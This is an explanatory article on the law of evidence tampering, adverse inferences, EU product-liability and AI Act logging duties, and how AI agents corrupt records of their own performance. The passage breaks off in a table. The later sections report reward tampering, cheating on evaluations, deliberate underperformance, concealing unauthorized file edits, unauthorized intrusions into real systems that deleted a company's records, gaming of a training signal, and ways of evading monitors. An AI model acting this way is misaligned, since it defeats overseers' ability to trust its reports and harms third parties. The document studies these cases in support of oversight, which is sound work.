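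The legal scholar Andrew Jennings argues that a complicated business cannot run without records, whether or not it is legal. This is one reason designs of this kind can work even against organized crime. He imagines a sales executive who bribes several people in installments. She needs a ledger to remember whom she has paid and whether they have done what she paid for. If her colleagues start paying bribes too, managers need everyone's ledgers to see whether the bribes are profitable. Jennings proposes making such records harder to create, to hinder the crime, and encouraging organizations to keep the ones that exist, to help investigators. He admits that the two policies seem contradictory.

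Design also has drawbacks. It may require more surveillance or longer interrogations, which are expensive and give officials more opportunities for abuse. Sanchirico replies that sanctions are expensive too, since a court has to investigate the tampering and hold hearings. The dispute over sanctions in *Coleman* took almost a year.

His methods suit some kinds of tampering better than others. A private litigant can't offer immunity to the other side's employees, and a person who deletes the only copy of a private note has no accomplice to worry about. Sanchirico doesn't propose abolishing sanctions, but he argues that the law should rely more on design against tampering than it does against crimes such as theft.

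### Whether leniency can be justified

Two years earlier, Sanchirico had defended the existing law against two complaints. Critics thought it was too lax, because courts rarely punished tampering even though it seemed widespread. They also thought it was short-sighted, because it dealt mainly with tampering close to a lawsuit and so encouraged companies to destroy evidence earlier. He replied that both features are easier to defend if, as he believed, trials matter mainly because they shape everyday behavior.

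The first defence depends on distinguishing two groups of tamperers. A tougher penalty persuades some, whom Sanchirico calls marginal, to stop. Others, whom he calls infra-marginal, carry on and receive a larger penalty on average. Penalising the second group more heavily does little for a court interested only in the truth if the evidence is still missing, but it can discourage the original wrongdoing.

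In the brake example, suppose the stake is $1 million and the chance of detection is 20%. The manufacturer expects to pay $900,000 if it keeps the memo, but only $360,000 if it shreds the memo and the worst it faces is an adverse inference. Adding a $1 million fine for shredding raises the second figure to $560,000. The manufacturer still shreds the memo, but selling an unsafe brake now costs it $200,000 more, which gives it a reason to design a safer one.

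This benefit runs out at a fine of $2.7 million, where shredding the memo and keeping it cost the same. Above that, the manufacturer keeps the memo and pays at most $900,000 on average, however large the fine. Sanchirico calls the benefits to everyday behavior "self-dampening" and the benefits to truth-finding "self-enhancing". A system meant to improve behavior may therefore reasonably stop well short of eliminating tampering, especially since enforcement costs money.

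This is a good argument for moderation, but it does not show that the current level of enforcement is right. If the chance of a sanction is anything like 7%, tougher treatment would probably still raise the expected penalty for wrongdoing.

The law's focus on tampering close to a lawsuit also makes sense, because late tampering is more valuable to the tamperer. Once a company knows what the claim is, it can pick out the three emails that would lose the case. If it destroys documents years earlier, it has to guess which ones matter, and will throw away many that it needs for its business or its own defence.

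### Avoidance that the law cannot punish

The law cannot punish every way of avoiding detection or punishment. A company may decide never to write anything down, and a defendant may fight a criminal charge with every lawful argument. In *(Non)Regulable Avoidance and the Perils of Punishment*, Jacob Nussim and Avraham Tabbach find that punishing the avoidance the law can reach does not necessarily reduce avoidance overall or deter the original crime. Leaving some punishable avoidance alone, or even subsidizing it, might be better.

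Raising the penalty for one method of concealment could lead to more crime. In an invented example, a company could pay three bribes, which would earn it $600,000, $300,000 and $150,000. It can keep records of the bribes and shred them, or it can keep no records, which costs $500,000 in confusion and mistakes but makes detection unlikely. Congress then raises the penalty for shredding.

| Method | Fixed cost | Expected punishment per bribe | Bribes worth paying | Profit |
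|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shredding, before the change | None | $200,000 | 2 | $500,000 |
| Shredding, after the change | None | $500,000 | 1 | $100,000 |
| No written records | $500,000 | $100,000 | 3 | $250,000 |

Before the change, the company pays two bribes and shreds documents. Afterwards it stops writing things down, and once it has accepted that cost, it might as well pay all three bribes. Its profit has halved, so some companies in its position would give up bribery, but those that continue pay more bribes.

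*Detection Avoidance*, by contrast, treats a penalty for tampering as an addition to the penalty for the original violation, so it always helps deter that violation. This holds when people choose only whether to commit a single violation, but it can fail when they also choose how many to commit.

It is hard to say how often this happens. It requires a method of concealment that does not get much harder as the amount of crime increases. Jennings's sales executive is a counterexample, because the more people she bribes, the more she needs her ledger. Doing without records is probably a better substitute for shredding in small schemes than in large ones.

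Nussim and Tabbach (2009), in *Deterrence and avoidance*, find that punishment for the crime itself may also fail to deter, and may even increase crime, when offenders can invest in avoiding punishment. They find that improving the legal alternatives to crime, for example through vocational training, reduces both crime and avoidance.

Tabbach, in *The Social Desirability of Punishment Avoidance*, goes further and argues that the law should sometimes encourage offenders to spend money on avoiding punishment. The spending hurts the offender, as a fine would, and may replace a prison sentence that costs the public more. But Tabbach does not conclude that punishing avoidance is undesirable. The argument also covers only the cost of deterring crime. In a civil suit, the manufacturer's spending on shredders does not compensate the driver with the faulty brake.

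### The case for sanctions

Pollis (2016), in *Trying the Trial*, argues that misconduct in litigation is common because it is profitable and mostly goes unchecked. He wants jurors to hear about the misconduct because it is evidence of a weak case and because telling them would give lawyers a reason to behave better.

One of Pollis's examples is the Ford Explorer, which tended to roll over. After a California jury found Ford liable for an accident that left a woman paraplegic, Ford's lawyer tried to avoid punitive damages by apologizing for having "knowingly put a defective product out on the market". Ford still denied liability in later rollover trials, and persuaded judges to keep the apology from the jurors. Pollis complains that litigants can try a tactic in one courtroom without having it held against them in the next. Ford had not destroyed any evidence, but the complaint also applies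 to parties that do.

In a footnote, Sanchirico doubts that this kind of proposal would reduce tampering. Letting jurors hear about tampering also works by making liability more likely, so he regards it as another piggyback sanction. The first table suggests that the effect depends on the strength of the party's case. If a company has an even chance of winning on an honest record, an adverse inference that is certain to lose it the case deters it once the chance of detection exceeds 37.5%. Pollis's proposal could therefore influence many ordinary litigants, who have arguable cases. It would do little to deter a company that already expects to lose, unless jurors also punished it with higher damages.

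Nance's proposal to replace adverse inferences with sanctions from the judge looks better from this point of view. Issue preclusion has the same limit as a harsh presumption, because a party can lose an issue only once. A separate award of money, which is the F in the formula, doesn't have that limit. The award still gives the company a reason to hide its tampering, and it can't deter a company that has no money left to pay. But a manufacturer that would lose the case anyway may well fear the award, even though it has no reason to fear a presumption.

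## Presumptions against a party that does not produce its records

A court can punish tampering only if it finds out about it. Some legal rules avoid this problem by attaching consequences to a missing witness or record, so nobody has to prove that a party destroyed anything on purpose.

### The missing-witness rule

In *Graves v. United States* (1893), the U.S. Supreme Court said that if a party has it "peculiarly within his power" to produce witnesses who could help explain the events, and does not do so, this creates a presumption that their testimony would have been unfavorable. Graves was on trial for murder, and the prosecutor had commented on his wife's absence. The law at the time did not let her testify, so her absence could not support the presumption, and the Court reversed the conviction.

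The leading English case is *Wisniewski v Central Manchester Health Authority* (1998), a claim over brain damage at birth in which one of the hospital's doctors did not give evidence. Lord Justice Brooke held that a judge may treat a witness's absence as weakening the evidence of the party who could have called the witness, or as strengthening the other side's, but only if the other side already has some evidence on the point, however weak. A good reason for the absence removes the inference, and a credible but imperfect one may reduce it.

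### The Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) has a firmer rule for documents and data. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, so an injured person does not have to show carelessness, but must still prove the defect, the damage and that one caused the other. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. "Product" now expressly includes software, except free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a business.

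Suppose a software-controlled insulin pump gives a patient too much insulin, and the manufacturer's servers hold a log of what the software did. Her claim would go through these steps:

1. **A plausible claim.** The patient presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, such as hospital records of a sudden fall in her blood sugar. She does not have to find the fault in the code.
2. **Disclosure.** At her request, the court requires the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal" (Article 9). The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. It can also make the manufacturer present the log in a form she can understand.
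3. **Failure to disclose.** If the manufacturer does not hand over the log, the court presumes that the pump was defective (Article 10). The manufacturer's reasons do not matter.
4. **Causation.** The court also presumes that the defect caused the damage if the damage is typical of that kind of defect.
5. **Rebuttal.** The manufacturer can try to disprove either presumption, for instance by testing the pump.

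This presumption goes further than the American one. Under Rule 37(e)(2), a judge may presume that lost information was unfavorable, but an unfavorable log might still leave doubt about whether the pump was defective. Article 10 requires the court to presume the defect itself. Its wording covers a failure to disclose any piece of relevant evidence, even a minor document, so judges will have to prevent excessive results mainly by limiting what they order parties to disclose.

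The fourth step may be hard to apply when the defect is only presumed. The court has to ask whether low blood sugar is typical of "the defect in question", but without the log nobody knows which defect that is. It makes sense to use the defect the patient alleges, since the manufacturer can produce the log if she is wrong.

A manufacturer can also obtain evidence from the patient, such as records of her meals and injections. Article 10 contains no matching presumption against a patient who refuses, so any penalty would have to come from national law.

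A separate presumption applies even if the manufacturer has disclosed everything. The court must presume a defect, causation or both if technical or scientific complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the patient shows that they are likely. This helps patients more where the standard of proof is higher. A German judge ordinarily has to be convinced of a fact, so showing only that it is likely is much easier. Under the American preponderance standard, a patient who showed that a fact was likely would be close to winning anyway.

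### When and where the Directive applies

The Directive applies to products that reach the EU market or enter service after December 8, 2026. The EU corrected this date in May from the original text's "9 December". Older products stay under the previous rules, so several years may pass before courts have ruled on many refusals to disclose.

Each member state has to put the Directive into national law by December 9, 2026, and many will be late. A few months before the deadline, the law firm Reed Smith's survey *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished and 12 other states had drafts. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Germany passed its law in October (Nicolas, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, 2026), so at least four of the 27 states are ready. Austria's government had still not put a bill before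 parliament on December 4 (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). In a state without such a law, an injured person generally can't rely on the Directive against a private company, though courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as possible.

National laws may also differ, although the Directive mostly forbids stricter or looser rules. Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties". Belgium's government has acknowledged that the disclosure duty goes beyond the country's existing rules on producing documents. In countries with little tradition of discovery, the power to get the log may matter more than the presumption, because patients there have often had to sue without seeing the other side's files.

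### Logging duties in the AI Act

A patient can obtain a log only if someone made and kept one. The EU's AI Act requires both for high-risk AI systems, which include systems used in sensitive areas such as hiring (listed in Annex III) and many that are part of regulated products such as medical devices (Annex I).

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify dangerous situations and monitor the system in use. For remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd, the log must at least show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match and who checked the result.

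Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* reproduces the rule for providers, the companies that develop a system or sell it under their name. Providers must keep the logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other law, especially data-protection law, provides otherwise. Article 26 places the same duty on deployers, the organizations that use the system. A hospital and the company that supplied its diagnostic software may therefore each have to keep part of the record.

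None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them until December 2, 2027, for systems in Annex III and August 2, 2028, for those in Annex I. Morrison Foerster's *European Digital Compliance* (2026) confirms that the amendment took effect on July 27, 2026. Systems on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

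The AI Act allows fines for breaking its logging rules, but it does not require a court to presume anything in a claim for compensation. The Product Liability Directive may provide such a presumption. Under Article 10(2)(b), a court presumes a defect if the product does not meet a mandatory safety requirement intended to protect against the risk of the damage suffered. A lawyer for the patient could argue that Article 12 of the AI Act is such a requirement, because logs help the manufacturer notice dangerous doses and correct the software. The manufacturer would reply that a missing log does not itself cause an insulin overdose.

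The patient's argument is reasonable when the system was built without the required logging, because the product then breaks the rule. It is weaker when the system made a log and the manufacturer deleted it too soon, because Article 19 regulates what the company does with the log, not how the product works. No court has decided either question.

A provider may be able to delete a log after six months, even though the Directive gives an injured person three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible. If the manufacturer has already deleted the log when the injured person asks for it, the log is probably no longer "at the defendant's disposal", so the presumption for failing to disclose would not apply. On that reading, a manufacturer that keeps the log and refuses to hand it over is worse off than one that deleted it on schedule.

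### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order companies to preserve and disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a company disobeyed either order, the court would have presumed the breach of duty of care that the evidence was meant to prove. The express power to order preservation would have helped with logs that were about to expire, but not with logs that had already been deleted.

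A second presumption concerned causation. Suppose an employer uses hiring software without the human checks that the law requires, and the software rejects a qualified applicant. The applicant might be able to prove that the checks were missing but not that this affected the result. Under the proposal, the court would have presumed that the employer's fault influenced the software's output if that was reasonably likely. The applicant would still have had to prove that the output caused the damage. A defendant could have rebutted either presumption.

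The Commission announced the withdrawal in 2025, formally because it foresaw no agreement on the proposal. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, describes the withdrawal as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make the bloc more competitive. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new AI liability rules. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, answered that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook.

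Kokalari's answer overlooks the difference between regulating a company and compensating the people it harms. The Product Liability Directive provides some compensation, but only for death, injury, damage to property not used solely for work, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for work at all. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be strictly liable for harm to people but not for money the agent loses. The rejected job applicant would also have to rely on other national or EU law, without the help that the withdrawn proposal offered.

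### Crash data in Benavides v. Tesla

*Benavides v. Tesla*, a federal case in Miami, involved data that Tesla had but said it could not find. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, switched on. He dropped his phone and looked down for it, and the car went through a junction and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides, who was standing nearby, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

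Minutes after the crash, the car sent Tesla a package of video and sensor data. When the plaintiffs later asked for the package, Tesla said it did not have it. An expert for the plaintiffs then recovered data from the car's computer showing that the upload had taken place, and Tesla found its copy. The company denied hiding the data deliberately. In August 2025 the jury held Tesla 33% responsible and awarded about $243 million against it, including $200 million in punitive damages. Jurors do not give reasons, so nobody can tell how much the dispute over the data affected the verdict.

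If the data had never turned up, the plaintiffs would have struggled under Rule 37(e)(2), because an honest failure to find a file is not intent to deprive. Article 10 fits these facts better because it applies to a company that has the evidence and fails to produce it, even in good faith. But the plaintiffs would still have needed to show that Tesla had the data, which they learned only from the car. A legal duty to make and keep the log would help, because a company required to have a record can't easily explain its absence by saying it never existed.

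### Who should bear the risk of a missing record

The argument for these rules starts from what each side knows and controls. According to an article on Mondaq, a legal news site, manufacturers typically know far more about their products than the people injured by them, and disclosure moves some of the work of investigation to "those best placed to bear it". Manufacturers are also best placed to keep records. The pump's manufacturer, not the patient, decides what the software logs, how long the servers store it and whether there is a backup.

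A presumption can change whether the manufacturer stores logs. Suppose storing logs costs €2 per pump, one pump in 10,000 leads to a claim for €100,000, and patients win half of these claims when the court can see the logs. Suppose also that without the logs, whoever has the burden of proof loses. The table shows what the manufacturer expects to pay per pump.

| Rule | Keeps logs | Keeps no logs |
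|---|---|---|
| The patient must prove a defect | €7 | €0 |
| The court presumes a defect if there are no logs | €7 | €10 |

Under the first rule, the manufacturer saves €7 per pump by keeping no logs. Under the second, keeping them saves money as long as storage costs less than €5. The second rule's main advantage over a penalty for tampering is that it works without anyone being caught deleting a file, because it depends only on whether the patient gets the log after asking for it.

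The Product Liability Directive does not go that far, because its disclosure rule covers only evidence the manufacturer still has. It encourages companies to produce records more than to create them. To get the full effect shown in the table, a legislature would have to combine a duty to keep logs with a presumption against a party that breaches it.

The objection to this presumption is that careful companies lose records too. The disclosure models suggest that presuming a defect is unfair when a server fire has left a company with no records to produce. The right to rebut may be of little use if the log was the only evidence that could have shown the pump was not defective.

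How much this matters depends partly on the size of the company. Suppose a careful manufacturer still loses the logs for 5% of its pumps. It expects to pay €10 in claims on each of those pumps instead of €5, which adds only 25 cents to the average cost of a pump. A large company can treat that as an ordinary expense. A developer who works alone and faces a single claim can't spread the loss, and may owe €100,000 for a fault that did not exist. Januschewsky, who builds software for his own small business, argues that the new liability rules matter more than the AI Act to firms like his.

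An exception for innocent losses would protect such developers, but if it is too generous, companies will falsely claim that their records were lost by accident. *Wisniewski* suggests a workable compromise in which the court reduces the inference according to how credible the explanation is. A developer could show, for example, that backups ran every night and that a server fire destroyed both copies. The court could then treat careful and careless companies differently without having to find that anyone acted deliberately.

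Strict rules also encourage companies to keep too many records. The California Supreme Court worried about this in *Cedars-Sinai*, and the concern is greater when the records describe people's health or movements. The AI Act allows data-protection law to shorten the six-month minimum, but a company afraid of a presumption may keep everything as long as the law permits.

A presumption that applies only when records are missing also doesn't deter a party from falsifying them. The manufacturer in the table expects to pay €7 per pump with honest logs. If it could secretly edit the logs so they always cleared the pump, it would pay only the €2 for storage plus the cost of editing. Once deletion stops being profitable, falsification becomes more tempting, so courts still need a way to check the log, such as a copy the manufacturer can't change.

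## How AI agents corrupt records of their own performance

Like the pump manufacturer, an AI agent can sometimes edit the log that people will use to judge it. Suppose a developer asks an agent to make a slow program faster. The agent changes the code and runs it many times. A separate program then scores the new version by checking that its answers are correct and timing it. In an evaluation, people use the score to judge how capable the agent is. In reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error, the score is a reward, and training makes the agent more likely to repeat whatever it did before a high reward.

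An agent may be able to tamper with several parts of the process that scores its work. It might change the scoring program to always report success, or change the timing data that the program reads. If people rate the work, it might give them a false summary. It might also delete or falsify the logs that investigators read afterwards, which doesn't change the score but makes a wrong score harder to notice. NIST, the US standards agency, points out that agents can often run code or go online, which gives them many unintended ways to complete a task.

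### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, call everything that produces the reward the "reward process". Reward tampering is the agent's inappropriate influence on that process. They illustrate it with an agent that moves around a grid, pushing rocks and diamonds. Its task is to bring diamonds, but not rocks, to a goal area. Two settings, each either +1 or −1, determine what the objects are worth:

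reward = (diamond setting × diamonds in the goal area) + (rock setting × rocks in the goal area)

The settings start reversed, so the agent earns points for rocks and loses them for diamonds. If the agent walks to the user's square, the user corrects both settings. But the agent can also flip the settings itself by stepping on two other squares in the grid.

Suppose there is one diamond and two rocks. Once the objects are in place, the agent receives a reward at each step. The table compares this reward with the one the user meant to give.

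| What the agent does | Reward received | Reward intended |
|---|---|---|
| Visits the user, then brings the diamond | 1 | 1 |
| Avoids the user and brings both rocks | 2 | −2 |
| Sets both settings to +1 and brings everything | 3 | −1 |

An agent that only maximizes the reward it receives will choose the last option. The middle option also counts as tampering, even though the agent alters nothing, because it keeps the user from correcting the settings.

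In another version the settings are correct, but the reward function calculates the reward from what the agent's camera shows. The agent can add fake diamonds to the image and collect the maximum reward without moving any real ones. Everitt and colleagues call this tampering with the input to the reward function. A falsified log works in much the same way, since it misleads a judge whose reasoning may be sound.

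Everitt and colleagues prefer removing the incentive to tamper to relying on barriers, because they expect a sufficiently capable agent to find a way around most defences. In one of their designs, the agent judges its plans by its current reward function, so it gains nothing by rewriting the function. But if it foresees how a correction will change its later behavior, it may avoid the user to prevent the correction. In their example, where the user wants diamonds but the settings wrongly reward rocks, such an agent may keep those settings and collect rocks. An agent that ignores this effect when planning neither avoids the user nor touches the settings, so the user can correct it and it collects diamonds.

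One solution to the camera problem is to base the reward on the agent's own estimate of where the diamonds are. That works only if the reward function can interpret the estimate correctly. These designs resemble Sanchirico's proposal to make tampering unproductive instead of punishing it more. However, the results are about idealized agents, and Everitt and colleagues left practical training methods to later work.

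### What counts as tampering

Someone who doesn't know what the two setting squares control would see an agent stepping on one as just walking across the grid. Everitt and colleagues therefore argue that tampering can be identified only after someone has specified which part of the world is the reward function and what is supposed to happen to it. The user assumes, openly or tacitly, that certain conditions will hold, and the agent tampers with the reward function if it causes one of them to fail. In the grid, the conditions are that the agent doesn't walk around the user or step on the setting squares.

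Inputs need a similar standard, because an agent can change them innocently. An agent's camera shows something different whenever the agent turns its head. The agent tampers with this input only if it changes how the picture relates to the facts by more than the designer intended to allow.

In law, the duty to preserve likewise helps to separate spoliation from ordinary tidying up. But that duty can bind a company even if nobody has told it which emails to keep. An agent has no comparable body of law to consult, so it has to rely on its training, its instructions and whatever it can work out from the task.

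If an agent rewrites a test, a developer who forbade any changes has a much stronger complaint than one who said nothing, because programmers often have good reason to change a test that is wrong. The definition also covers a developer who only tacitly assumed the tests would stay fixed, but people could dispute what that developer assumed.

### Tampering, gaming and doing the work

Everitt and colleagues do not count as tampering what they call gaming, where the agent exploits a badly chosen measure without interfering with how it is applied. Suppose an agent is asked to make a program faster, and the scoring program always times the result on the same three inputs. The agent could have its program look up stored answers for those inputs. The measured times would be accurate, but the program would be no faster on anything else. Changing the clock would be tampering, while finding a better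 algorithm would improve the record honestly.

When an agent games a measure, the developer still has a true record and can use it to discover that the measure was bad. Tampering makes the record itself unreliable. The law similarly distinguishes a one-sided but truthful letter to a regulator from a forged one.

Researchers sometimes classify the same behavior differently. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026), which draws on a close reading of hundreds of agent logs, lists returning stored answers under "shortcuts". It lists both changing evaluation code to report success and exploiting bugs in a scoring function under "infrastructure manipulation". Under Everitt and colleagues' definition, exploiting such a bug would be gaming if the agent didn't change the function or its inputs.

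The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, uses a still broader category. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines "cheating" as reaching a goal through a shortcut outside the task's scope or against its rules. An agent that searches the internet for a solution may be cheating without having altered any record, so rates of cheating overstate how often agents corrupt evidence.

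### From a laboratory experiment to ordinary tests

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models learn to tamper with their rewards. They trained a model on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious dishonesty, from flattering a user's political views to altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. They then gave it a new task in which it could access the code that computed its reward. It changed its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.14%, and in seven of those it also altered tests that would have revealed the change. A comparison model trained only to be helpful did not tamper with its reward in 100,000 trials.

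The experiment suggested that minor dishonesty learned in training can develop into reward tampering. But the researchers had designed the tasks to encourage dishonesty, and even then the model rarely tampered. In more recent evaluations, agents have interfered with scoring without such preparation. NIST cites observations by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, of models changing tests or scoring code to raise their scores, often successfully.

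UK AISI found that every model it examined sometimes tried to cheat in its cybersecurity tests without being prompted to. The tests ask a model to find a hidden sequence of characters in a simulated computer network. More capable models did not cheat consistently more or less, so AISI thinks the details of training matter as well as ability. AISI treats its figures as lower bounds because the automated monitor it used to search for cheating may have missed some attempts.

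One of AISI's tasks was impossible because the testers had set it up wrongly. The model kept trying and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into the evaluation's own infrastructure. The attempt triggered a security alert but did no damage. An honest agent could only have reported failure on this task, so the case is better evidence of what agents do under pressure than of how often they do it.

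Interference can make a test result almost useless even if the testers notice it. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that METR recorded a higher rate of cheating for GPT-5.6 Sol than for any other publicly tested model. The model exploited bugs, extracted hidden solutions and then tried to hide what it had done. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is roughly how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes about half the time. Its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how it treated the cheating attempts. METR did not consider any of these figures reliable.

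### Covering tracks

Anthropic has reported some of the clearest cases of concealment by an AI model. In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic wrote that earlier versions broke rules and then tried to hide it in fewer than 0.001% of interactions during internal testing. This happened while the model was attempting ordinary tasks, rather than in tests designed to provoke deception.

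In one case, the model had to estimate a quantity and accidentally obtained the exact answer by a method it was not allowed to use. Instead of reporting this, it tried to solve the problem independently and reasoned that its final answer should not be too accurate. This is an odd case of falsification, because the model was willing to make its answer worse to make the record look honest. In another case, the model found a way to edit files it had no permission to edit, then took steps to keep the edits out of the project's change history.

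Anthropic found no clear cases of this kind in the final version. Its automated monitoring found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million transcripts of Claude Code, its programming tool. Anthropic cautions that the rate may be higher where there are more obvious opportunities for a cover-up. Even a very low rate can produce many cases if people use a model often enough.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* collects 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against their users' intentions. METR scores each case for deception and for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task. It found elements of both in 25 cases, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. But no agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its transcript or other logs. METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all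 44 cases.

The catalogue is not a random sample. METR chose 18 of the cases from its own evaluations because they were interesting, found 24 in public documents and received two anonymously from companies. Thirteen of the public cases come from Anthropic's Mythos Preview system card, so the catalogue partly duplicates that card's evidence. A case in which an agent erased all the evidence would be unlikely to appear in the catalogue, and Sanchirico found the same problem in estimates of evidence tampering by people. METR acknowledges that there may be much more severe incidents that companies failed to notice or report.

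METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes an experiment that gives some idea of whether an agent could erase its records. A METR researcher took the agent's place, working inside Anthropic, and tried to defeat the software that monitors the company's agents. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort, but the software would have caught the attempt almost immediately if it had also monitored the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR therefore thinks that current models would find it very hard to defeat the monitors, since they rely on written reasoning for difficult tasks and a monitor can read it.

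Newer models may be better at telling when they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a tentative test from November 2026, using a task designed to tempt models to cheat. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% after peralice added a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behavior. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

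Across a larger set of such tasks, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time, compared with about 30% for the next-best model. At first peralice thought some of the cheating flagged by the graders was a false alarm, because the model's descriptions of its work seemed honest. Closer inspection showed that the descriptions gave slightly different numbers from the code, and that the difference changed what the solutions did. A mismatch like this can be a mistake, but it still shows why a grader should compare the agent's summary with the work itself.

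### Serious misconduct without concealment

An agent can do serious harm and leave a complete record of it. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target and deleted some of the company's records.

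Anthropic found that the models never tried to conceal evidence of what they had done. They were recklessly pursuing the task they had been given. The deleted company records show that deletion alone does not establish tampering. Anthropic examined the fourth incident, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, less thoroughly than the others, so its conclusion about that incident is weaker.

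That finding does not extend to a separate set of UK AISI tests, in which the testers deliberately enabled internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) states that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations.

A complete record can still mislead. Mythos 5's written reasoning repeatedly described the internet as a simulation. Anthropic later gave the unaltered transcript to a monitor that reads models' reasoning, and the monitor missed the incident because it accepted the agent's own account of what it was doing.

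### To mislead, to get a score, or by accident

An agent might overwrite a log of a failed test to free disk space, to keep the scoring program from finding the failure, or to hide the failure from the developer. To tell these motives apart, investigators can use the same clues as courts, such as timing and selective deletion. They can also question the agent, read its reasoning, examine its internal activity, and run it again with one fact changed.

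A model's written reasoning sometimes shows that it acted deliberately, as with the estimate that was not supposed to be too accurate. UK AISI also found cases in which a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead, which rules out an accident. But models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning, so a lack of incriminating reasoning is little evidence that a model acted innocently.

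Questioning the agent is less reliable. UK AISI found that models did not consistently admit attempts to cheat, and described them as wrong less than half the time. Even when they admitted what they had done, they often said it was allowed. AISI accepts that some of these answers may reflect misunderstanding, and it does not use "cheating" to imply deceptive intent.

After the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic became cautious about models' self-reports. In July 2026 it had suggested that its models attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated. In September it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what the models said they believed. When Anthropic later asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might be causing real harm, the model acknowledged the possibility in 13% of answers. This rose to 27% when Anthropic told the model that its answer was a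 private note the operators would not read.

Anthropic got better evidence by rerunning the agent from the point in the transcript where Mythos 5 was about to decide on the malicious package, with added signs that the internet was real. The model wrote that its target might be real in 88% of runs with these signs, up from about 11% without them, but it went beyond its test environment in about 45% of runs either way. If the model had done so only because it mistakenly believed the internet was simulated, weakening that belief should have made more difference. Telling the model directly that the system was on the public internet did stop it from uploading the package by the original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do so.

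These results fit recklessness better than an innocent mistake or a wish to cause harm. The Delaware court also relied on recklessness in the WWE case. When an agent has altered a log, an investigator could do something no court can do with a human defendant, which is to rerun the events. The investigator could change whether the log affects the score, or whether anyone will read it, and see which change stops the alteration. This method has limits, because a rerun that starts halfway through keeps everything the agent had already done, and the agent may continue in the same direction.

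Anthropic's evidence from inside the models is harder to interpret. In the cover-ups by early versions of Mythos Preview, it found internal activity associated with concealment and avoiding suspicion, even where the written reasoning was ambiguous. Anthropic took this as a sign that the models were aware they were being deceptive. In a small number of training episodes, it found signs that the model was reasoning internally about how a grader would score its work, without writing this down. In one, the model was working out how to keep the grader from noticing certain actions. But Anthropic warned in its September assessment that a tool it uses to put a model's internal activity into words can invent explanations. The evidence is most convincing when it matches what the agent did, as it does for the edits kept out of the change history.

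Anthropic concluded that early versions of Mythos Preview hid their actions to finish their assigned tasks, not to serve an unrelated hidden goal. So an agent can alter a record to mislead the grader as a means of getting a score.

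## Adverse inference as a rule for scoring an agent

A developer who finds that an agent has deleted part of its log still has to score the episode (one attempt at the task). The law of spoliation suggests that if a record the agent was required to leave intact is missing or altered, the developer should score the episode as if the record were unfavorable. An agent that deletes its test results would then get the same score as an agent whose tests failed. Some developers already use similar rules, but no published work appears to propose one as an adverse inference, so the comparison is original to this reference.

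*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes what happened without such a rule when the coding company Cursor trained its model, Composer, on interactions with real users. Composer reads files and runs commands by sending tool calls, which are structured requests to other software. At first, Cursor discarded every example that contained an invalid tool call. Composer learned to send invalid calls deliberately when it was likely to fail a task, because a discarded example could never lower its reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

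### Turning the legal steps into design choices

| Legal step | What a court asks | What the developer has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | Did the party have to keep this evidence? | Which records the agent must leave intact |
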